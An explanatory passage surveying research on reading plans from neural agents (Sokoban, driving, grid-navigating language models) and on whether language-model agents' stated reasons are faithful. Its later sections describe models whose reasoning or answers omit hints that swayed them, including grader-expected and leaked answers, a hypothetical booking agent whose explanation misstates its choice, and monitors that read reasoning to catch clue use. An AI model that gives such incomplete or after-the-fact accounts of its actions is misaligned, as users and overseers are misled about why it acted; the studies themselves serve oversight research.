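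The network solves more levels if researchers make it stand still for the first few steps. This suggests that it uses the time to plan, but complicated rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked for plans in the network's activations, the numbers it computes while playing. They count an agent as planning if it forms possible courses of action, evaluates them by their predicted consequences and acts on the result. A program could show a plan found this way to a user before the network moves any boxes.

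### An arrow for every square

Bush and colleagues first guessed what a plan might consist of. They defined two concepts for each square. One is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, and the other is the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. Each concept has five possible values (up, down, left, right and never). The correct value depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers know it only once the level is over.

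They then trained linear probes to predict these values from the activations. For a square with activations $g$, a probe calculates a score for each value $k$,

$$l_k = w_k \cdot g,$$

and predicts the value with the highest score. Training adjusts the probe's weights $w_k$ but leaves the network alone. A probe with five values and 32 activations has only 160 weights, far too few to solve the puzzle by itself.

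The right answer for most squares is "never", so a probe could be highly accurate by always predicting "never". Bush and colleagues instead used the F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most cases of a value and raises few false alarms. The table shows the average F1 score over the five values on 1,000 new levels, for probes given either the board itself or the activations of the network's second layer.

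| Input to the probe | Next push of a box | Next step of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Board, one square | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Board, 3 × 3 squares | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Activations, one square | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Activations, 3 × 3 squares | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The network's activations at a single square predict the arrows far better than the contents of nine squares of the board do. Adding the activations at neighbouring squares helps little, so the network seems to store each arrow at the square it belongs to.

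The same method gave evidence against another hypothesis, that the network stores a list of its next ten actions. Probes predicted those actions only slightly better from the activations than from the board. The plan is therefore more like a map of routes than a sequence of moves. A user can see from it where each box will go, but usually not which box will go first.

### Watching a route form

Bush and colleagues watched plans develop by drawing the arrows after each tick. In one level, the arrows first led a box down a corridor to the nearest target, which would have cut the agent off from another box. A few ticks later, they led the box along a longer route that left the corridor open. In another level, they first led two boxes to the same target, then led one elsewhere. Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at a time. This is much like bidirectional search,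 a standard planning method.

These are selected examples, and people can read too much into them, as they do with heat maps. A measurement across 1,000 levels makes the interpretation more convincing. The researchers held the agent still for five steps in each level, and during the 15 extra ticks the arrows became better predictions of its later behaviour.

The other measurement used levels with a trap. A box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and pushing it onto the target earns an immediate reward but seals off a second box at the far end. The network solved at least half of these levels without extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three extra steps to do so when it was 14 squares long. This fits a process in which the network has to extend a route backward from the far end before the route can affect the first move.

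### Changing the plan

A probe can find information in a network that doesn't affect its decisions, so the arrows might be only a by-product. To find out whether the network uses them, researchers have to change the arrows and see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match.

Bush and colleagues did this by adding a probe's weights for the desired value to the activations of a square:

$$g' = g + w_k.$$

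The researchers built levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. In the agent's activations, they added the weights for "never" at the squares of the short route and the weights for an arrow at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated it with random weights of similar size.

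| Layer changed | Agent walks the long way | With random weights | Agent pushes a box the long way | With random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights worked surprisingly often, though their success varied greatly from one set to the next. Some of the effect may therefore come from simply disrupting the short route. In a further test on 200 levels with the corridor trap, none of which the agent solved without extra time, adding suitable arrows enabled it to solve levels it had failed. Disruption alone would be unlikely to improve the agent's play, so it probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

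The table also shows why reading a plan and changing it are different tests. Single-square probes predicted box pushes best from the second layer, but changing the third layer affected those pushes more.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tried a more precise intervention on standard levels of the hardest grade. Their probe predicted box moves 50 steps ahead with over 90 percent accuracy. Changing an arrow for a box changed the agent's behaviour to match in 49.3 percent of cases. In 82.5 percent of cases, at least one of the three alternative directions worked without leading to an obvious dead end. For the agent's own steps, the two figures were only 7.1 and 20.7 percent. The network clearly uses its plans for boxes, but Bush's high figures for walking routes partly reflect levels in which only the choice of route mattered.

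### How path segments grow and join

In a follow-up paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read the plan without a probe. The network has 96 channels, each of which holds one number per square, and 59 of them store paths. In a channel for "right", for example, a high number at a square means a box there will go right. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels. Erasing only 37 path channels, chosen at random, still lowered it by 41.3 percent.

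The researchers then examined the weights that connect the channels and worked out how the network builds a route:

1. Some weights respond to boxes and targets and start a path segment next to them.
2. Others extend each segment by a square at a time, forward from the box and backward from the target, until the two meet. Weights for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a path turns mainly when it can't continue.
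3. Walls and other obstacles contribute negative numbers, which stop a segment from growing through them.
4. If a segment runs into trouble, the negative numbers spread back along it and erase it, which leaves room for another route.
5. Where two routes leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one survives.

This account can answer some contrastive questions, though not always in a way that users would like. Suppose a box can reach its target equally well by going either down then right or right then down. The network chooses down first because its weights for "down" happen to be slightly stronger. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes remained active.

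The network's path channels do not represent the length of a route. Given two routes, the agent usually takes the shorter one because its segments meet sooner, and the researchers used this knowledge to make the agent take a longer one. If a user asked why the agent took the shorter route, the answer "because it was shorter" would describe the route correctly but would not explain how the network chose it.

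The mechanism also bears on whether the network searches. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that it does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest value, because they could not find such values. The later study found that the strength of a path works partly like a value, since targets strengthen it, obstacles weaken it and the network follows the strongest path. The network therefore evaluates routes without calculating a total reward for each, whereas a conventional planner would calculate a total cost.

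The team found the same main components in four other networks trained separately. Using what they had learned, they multiplied the extension weights by 1.4, which let a network trained on levels of 10 × 10 squares solve one of 40 × 40. They describe their analysis as partial and could not interpret 21 of the channels.

### What a user could learn from the arrows

The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. In the 2024 study, its plans were worse than usual at the start of these circles (an F1 score of 51 percent, compared with 68 percent at similar times in other levels) and improved faster while it walked. Making the agent stand still for six steps at the start of a level removed about three quarters of the early circles. If a user asks why the agent is circling, the answer is usually that its plan isn't ready. A policy graph built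 from its behaviour would probably class the circling as unintentional.

For most other questions, the arrows show what the agent is going to do but not why. When a route through a corridor disappears, a user can see that the network dropped it but has to work out from the board what was wrong with it. Bush and colleagues supplied such reasons themselves. The displayed plans also often contain small mistakes, such as a missing arrow. Each square shows only the next push, so the display leaves out the later push of a second box across the same square in another direction.

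A larger obstacle is that someone has to guess the right concepts for each task. In a version of Pac-Man, Bush and colleagues found little sign of the concept that had worked for the agent's steps in Sokoban. A variant that covered only the next 16 steps did better, but they suspect it only correlates with what the network represents. Sokoban is also unusually convenient because the network's memory has the same layout as the board. Preliminary tests on a network without recurrent memory found similar plans, but that network also kept the board's layout. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) calls such studies task-specific, which seems fair.

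AI systems may take over some of the guessing. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI research agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether the network forms plans, without showing them Bush's results. On average, the agents recovered 75.8 percent of the main findings in Bush's paper. They did best at finding concepts to probe for, but struggled to use those concepts for interventions and missed that routes grow from both ends. Other AI research systems recovered at most 19.2 percent, partly because they chose unsuitable concepts early.

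### Driving networks and language models

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied similar methods to a more practical task. They divided a simulated car's surroundings into 64 cells and trained probes to predict, one to four seconds ahead, which cell each vehicle would occupy. In one example, the driving network wrongly predicted the path of a car alongside, and its own planned path curved when it should have gone straight. When the researchers corrected the prediction inside the network, the planned path straightened.

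This could become a good explanation of a bad manoeuvre, namely that the car misjudged where another vehicle was going. The probes also showed that the networks often registered the dangerous vehicle too late in near-collisions. But the reported improvements are in the plans the probes read out, which is weaker evidence than a change in how the car drives.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a language model finding its way through a grid. The model has 20 billion parameters, over ten thousand times as many as the Sokoban network of 2024. A small decoding network used the model's activations to predict its next action correctly in up to 66.5 percent of cases, and its next five in 7.3 percent. Random guessing would get all five right about 0.1 percent of the time, so the activations contain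 some information about later moves, but far less than a usable plan.

The researchers also decoded the model's rough map of the grid. On average, 57.9 percent of its wrong moves would have been right if that map had been accurate, which suggests that it often pursued the goal but was mistaken about where things were. Changing the activations in a single layer did not affect its behaviour at the positions they tested. Its behaviour changed only when they altered all the layers at once, so they could not establish that the model used the particular information they had decoded.

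Nobody has tested whether seeing a network's decoded plan helps users predict or correct an agent. The nearest evidence comes from *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which extracted readable features from the training of language-model agents and tested them with people. Some features that looked helpful were counterproductive when people used them.

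## A language-model agent that states its own reasons

A language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece. Users can ask an agent built on one what it plans to do, whereas reading a Sokoban network's plan takes a probe and a guess at which concepts to look for. In a language-model agent, a program runs the model in a loop. When the model writes a request to use a tool, such as a search or a payment service, the program carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next.

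Suppose an office worker tells such an agent to book a train to London that arrives before one o'clock and costs at most £90, and to enter the price in the team's budget file. The search returns two trains that meet both conditions. The 9:40 costs £84, and the booking site labels it "recommended". The 10:15 costs £62. The agent books the 9:40, and the worker asks why.

| What the worker may see | In this case | Record or claim |
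|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Arrive before one, spend at most £90, update the file | Record |
| Log of tool calls | Search, two results, booking at £84, new figure in the file | Record |
| Stated plan | "Find the cheapest train that arrives in time" | Record of the words, claim about what the agent will do |
| Reasoning text | "The 10:15 leaves little margin for delays" | Record of the words, claim about why it acted |
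| Answer composed afterwards | "I chose the earlier train in case of delays" | Claim |

The log is a record only if ordinary software, not the model, writes it. The model produced the reasoning text before it made the booking and reread it as it went on, so that text may have influenced the booking. The answer written afterwards can't have influenced it, and the model may write that answer just by reading the conversation and inferring a sensible reason, as an outsider would.

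The records show that the agent departed from its plan by choosing the 9:40 even though a cheaper train met the instructions. *From Features to Actions* (2026) argues that explanations of agents have to cover such sequences of actions and tool calls, not only the final text. But the log doesn't show whether the agent chose the 9:40 because of possible delays or because of the "recommended" label.

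### Reasons learned from Frogger players

Researchers used neural networks to produce reasons for an agent's actions before language models could run agents. *Rationalization* (2017) treated explanation as translation. A network turned the state of a game and the agent's move into an English sentence like one a human player might give for the same move.

Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, collected such sentences from 60 people who played Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. After each move, the game paused for ten seconds while the player explained the move aloud. The researchers trained a network on more than 2,000 of these explanations. For a move to the left, the network produced "I move to the left so I can jump onto the next log."

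The agent Ehsan and colleagues had in mind used Q-learning, so it would have moved left because that move had the highest expected reward. The mention of logs came from the human players. The researchers acknowledge that their rationales need not reveal how the agent decides. They value the rationales for being quick to produce and easy for non-experts to understand.

In the first user study, 128 people rated explanations of five moves. They liked the best human explanations most, then the network's, then sentences picked at random from the players' explanations. In a second study, 65 people compared two versions of the network. One took in only the squares near the frog, and the other took in the whole board and produced longer explanations that seemed to show planning ahead. The longer explanations gave 48 people more confidence in the agent, and the shorter ones did so for 15.

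Participants also rated whether a sentence helped them understand why the agent behaved as it did. Those ratings can only measure plausibility, because human players, not an agent, chose the moves in the videos.

In a language-model agent, by contrast, the same network writes the reasons and chooses the action. This makes faithful reasons possible but doesn't guarantee them. Many researchers still take the stated reasons at face value. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) examined 1,000 papers that used chain-of-thought (written-out reasoning) and found that 244 treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did.

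### Adding a hint

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as a path from the prompt $P$ through the reasoning text $C$ to the answer $A$:

$$P \to C \to A.$$

The agent's stated reasons are complete if they include everything in the prompt that affects the answer, and necessary if changing them changes the answer. If the prompt also affects the answer directly, the stated reasons can look convincing but omit what determined the answer.

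To test whether the train agent's stated reasons are complete, a tester could move the "recommended" label to the 10:15 and rerun the task several times. If the agent now usually books the 10:15 and cites the lower price, the label influenced its choice and its reasons left that out. Both versions of the task need to include the same request for reasons, because asking for an explanation can affect a model's decision, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out.

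Most experiments apply this idea to exam questions. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, Young had another language model judge whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

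| Hint in the prompt | Switched answers | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data tags attached to the question give this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Somebody obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

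The overall rate was 69.7 percent, but it ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size was a poor predictor of its rate. Even for a single model, the rate depends heavily on the test. Young found 74.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1, whereas in 2025 Chen and colleagues had reported 39 percent for it and 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a different judge and updates to the model explain the difference between the two DeepSeek-R1 figures.

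The choice of judge also made a large difference within Young's own data. A second procedure, which searched for keywords and consulted a panel of models only in doubtful cases, gave a rate of 97.3 percent for the professor hint, instead of 53.9 percent. A keyword search doesn't detect when a text mentions the professor but still presents the answer as the result of independent reasoning.

Users may learn about the hint even less often than these rates suggest. By Young's keyword count, about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but about 28.6 percent of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but a simpler explanation is that the prompt asked the models to select an answer, not to justify it, so a short reply would leave out the hint along with everything else. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati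 (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary of the reasoning, not the text itself.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that leaving out a hint makes an explanation incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful, because no short text can list everything that influenced a network. On three small Llama and Gemma models, the hint test classed at least 80 percent of the reasoning texts as unfaithful, but many of these passed other tests. For example, the answer sometimes changed when the researchers replaced the reasoning with three dots, so the reasoning had contributed to the answer.

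They also let the models try repeatedly. With the professor hint, the chance that the Gemma model mentioned it in at least one of 16 attempts rose to almost 90 percent. But a user sees only one attempt, and if each attempt had a 13 percent chance of mentioning the professor, 16 attempts would give about the same result. With hints in data tags, extra attempts hardly helped.

Their distinction is still fair, since people also select a few causes when they explain something. But calling the answer incomplete doesn't make it more useful, and the worker with the £84 ticket would probably want to know about the "recommended" label.

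### Changing the reasoning

Researchers edit an agent's reasoning text to test whether its answer depends on that text. *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaced steps in agents' reasoning and compared the final answers. In one case, it forced an agent to start from the premise that humans do not cause climate change. The agent's final answer was almost identical to its original one, with a similarity of 0.97. The paper concludes that the reasoning was a justification added afterwards. The agent may also have recovered from the false premise, as a user would want. The test shows that this premise did not control the answer, but not that the original reasoning had no effect.

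*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examines cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question, so it doesn't need to plant errors. The step-by-step reasoning stayed much the same, and only the closing statement of what had decided the answer changed. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning differed significantly when its answer did.

These experiments mostly concern answers to questions. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) examines the actions of language-model agents that play poker. The agents almost always did what they had just announced. Their actions contradicted the stated decision in 0.7 percent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4 percent for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A cruder method that inferred the decision from phrases in the text had put the rate for Haiku and Gemini at 22 to 26 percent,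 because agents often mention options they later reject.

The step from the reasons to the decision was less reliable. In one hand, Haiku estimated a 42 percent chance of winning when it needed 16.7 percent to break even. It restated its rule to raise if the chance exceeded the break-even figure by more than five percentage points, but then called, saying its hand was marginal. It misapplied its own rule in 218 of 1,928 decisions, and in 217 of those it was too cautious. In a separate run, an instruction to apply the rule mechanically cut the share of such decisions from 13.9 to 6.8 percent.

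A user could therefore trust these agents' announcements of what they were about to do, but not their stated rules. Someone who used the rule to predict Haiku's next move would expect bolder play than they got. The train agent's plan to take the cheapest train also failed to predict what it did.

### When imperfect reasoning is still informative

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that reasoning text can reveal a lot even when it omits things. The report treats the text as working notes rather than as the model's account of its own reasons. A model can use a simple hint without writing anything down, but if using the hint takes several steps, those steps should appear in the text.

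METR gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B mathematical problems they couldn't solve, along with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer, while others required the model to do a calculation or solve a puzzle. Of the 21,272 runs with clues too complex to use without written reasoning, only three plausibly contained neither the working nor any mention of the clue. METR then had another model, o3, read the reasoning without seeing the clue. It detected 99.3 percent of the cases in which a model had used a clue, and wrongly flagged 3.8 percent of genuine solutions.

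METR had to use an unusual prompt to get the models to rely on the clues, and acknowledges that this may have made them mention the clues more often. The detector was also told what to look for, whereas a user who asks "why?" usually doesn't know. And the result covers reasoning that is hard to do without writing it down. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also links the causal role of the text to the difficulty of the task. Preferring a train with a "recommended" label requires no working out, so the text is least dependable for a question like the worker's. If the agent had rearranged a week of meetings around the journey, the worker would probably learn more from its reasoning.

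### Can a model report its internal states?

An agent could give better answers afterwards if it had access to what went on inside its network. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) defines what would count as a report based on such access. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the internal state, so that changing the state would change the report. A model that correctly calls itself a language model may not meet the second condition, because it may just be repeating what it learned in training. The model also must not work out its state by reading its own earlier output, and the report must be more than a direct translation of the state into words.

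Researchers test whether a model's reports depend on its internal state by adding a pattern representing a concept to the network's activations, much as Bush and colleagues added arrows to the Sokoban network. In the experiments in *Latent Introspection* (2026), the researchers added the pattern during the first part of a conversation and removed it before asking the model about it. The visible text was the same with and without the pattern. Under some prompts, the models' answers still contained information about whether a concept had been added, and which one. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also found that reports depended causally on changes inside the network.

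*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found that a pattern for pain changed language models' behaviour and was still detectable at the point where the model forms its answer. Training could teach a model to name the pattern without error, but models without this training reported it no more often than in matched control conditions, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. A state can therefore affect what a model does without appearing in its reports about itself.

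All of these tests concern whether a single state is present. Explaining a booking is harder, because the model would have to report which of several influences decided its choice. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* notes that models can misdescribe even how they do calculations.

### Leaving only the wording to the language model

Designers can avoid much of this problem by having a BDI program or a planner make the decision and keep the log, while the language model only puts the log into words, as in the planning tool by Fouilhé and colleagues. In the train example, an ordinary program could discard late arrivals, sort the rest by price and store the comparison. It would have booked the 10:15, and the explanation "it was the cheapest train that arrives in time" would be true. The label could have affected the choice only if somebody had written the program to use it.

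Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando (2025), in *Let Me Talk to You!*, built such a system for agents written in Jason. Their program, ChatBDI, sends each agent extra plans for listing its beliefs and its other plans, without changing the agent's source code. When a user asks how a household robot gets beer for its owner, ChatBDI retrieves the relevant plans and a language model describes them. The description covers what the robot does in general, but explaining why it ordered beer on a particular afternoon would also require a log of its beliefs from that afternoon.

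The errors were measured in the opposite direction, when the system turned the user's sentence into a message the agent could process. On average, the system found the right term in the agent's vocabulary for 82.9 percent of sentences. It recognised the type of message, such as a question or a statement, in 63.6 percent of cases and got the exact content right in 25.2 percent. It got both the type and the content right in only 17.5 percent. These averages cover several small models running on a laptop. The best model for each task scored over 90 percent for the type and 45 percent for the content. The scoring also counted a message as wrong if it had a wrong capital letter.

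Gatti and colleagues did not score the sentences shown to the user. They regard translating the agent's messages into these sentences as easier, because each message already has a definite type and content, but they list misrepresenting the agent's intentions as a risk. A sentence can therefore be wrong even when the log is correct. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* found that a language model invented far less when it had to reason from a structured description of an agent's behaviour.

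Users may not even prefer fluent wording. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) cites a user study in which people found a language model's explanations of a robot less understandable and less trustworthy than template-based ones. A more basic problem with the hybrid design is that somebody must program the criteria in advance, and people often turn to language-model agents for tasks that nobody has programmed.

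### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

A fluent explanation can persuade people to accept a mistake. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong.

Palod and colleagues compared several kinds of explanation on difficult science and mathematics problems. They recruited five groups of 25 people with a high-school education, who could follow the explanations but not solve the problems. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The share of wrong answers that participants accepted can be calculated from the published precision and recall.

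| What participants saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Full reasoning text | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning texts persuade people without informing them and that only the two-sided explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their results don't support so sharp a contrast. The full reasoning text led to as many correct judgements as the two-sided explanation, and it raised acceptance of correct answers by 15 points but of wrong ones by only two. The one-sided argument looks worst when the answer is wrong, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so even its 11-point gap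 from the two-sided explanation could be due to chance.

Unlike many users of agents, the participants also had nothing to check the answers against. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance*, links to sources and visible inconsistencies within an explanation both made people rely less on wrong answers. An agent's tool log can serve as the source. If the train agent showed its search results next to its remark about delays, the worker would see the £62 train and could decide whether 35 extra minutes were worth £22.
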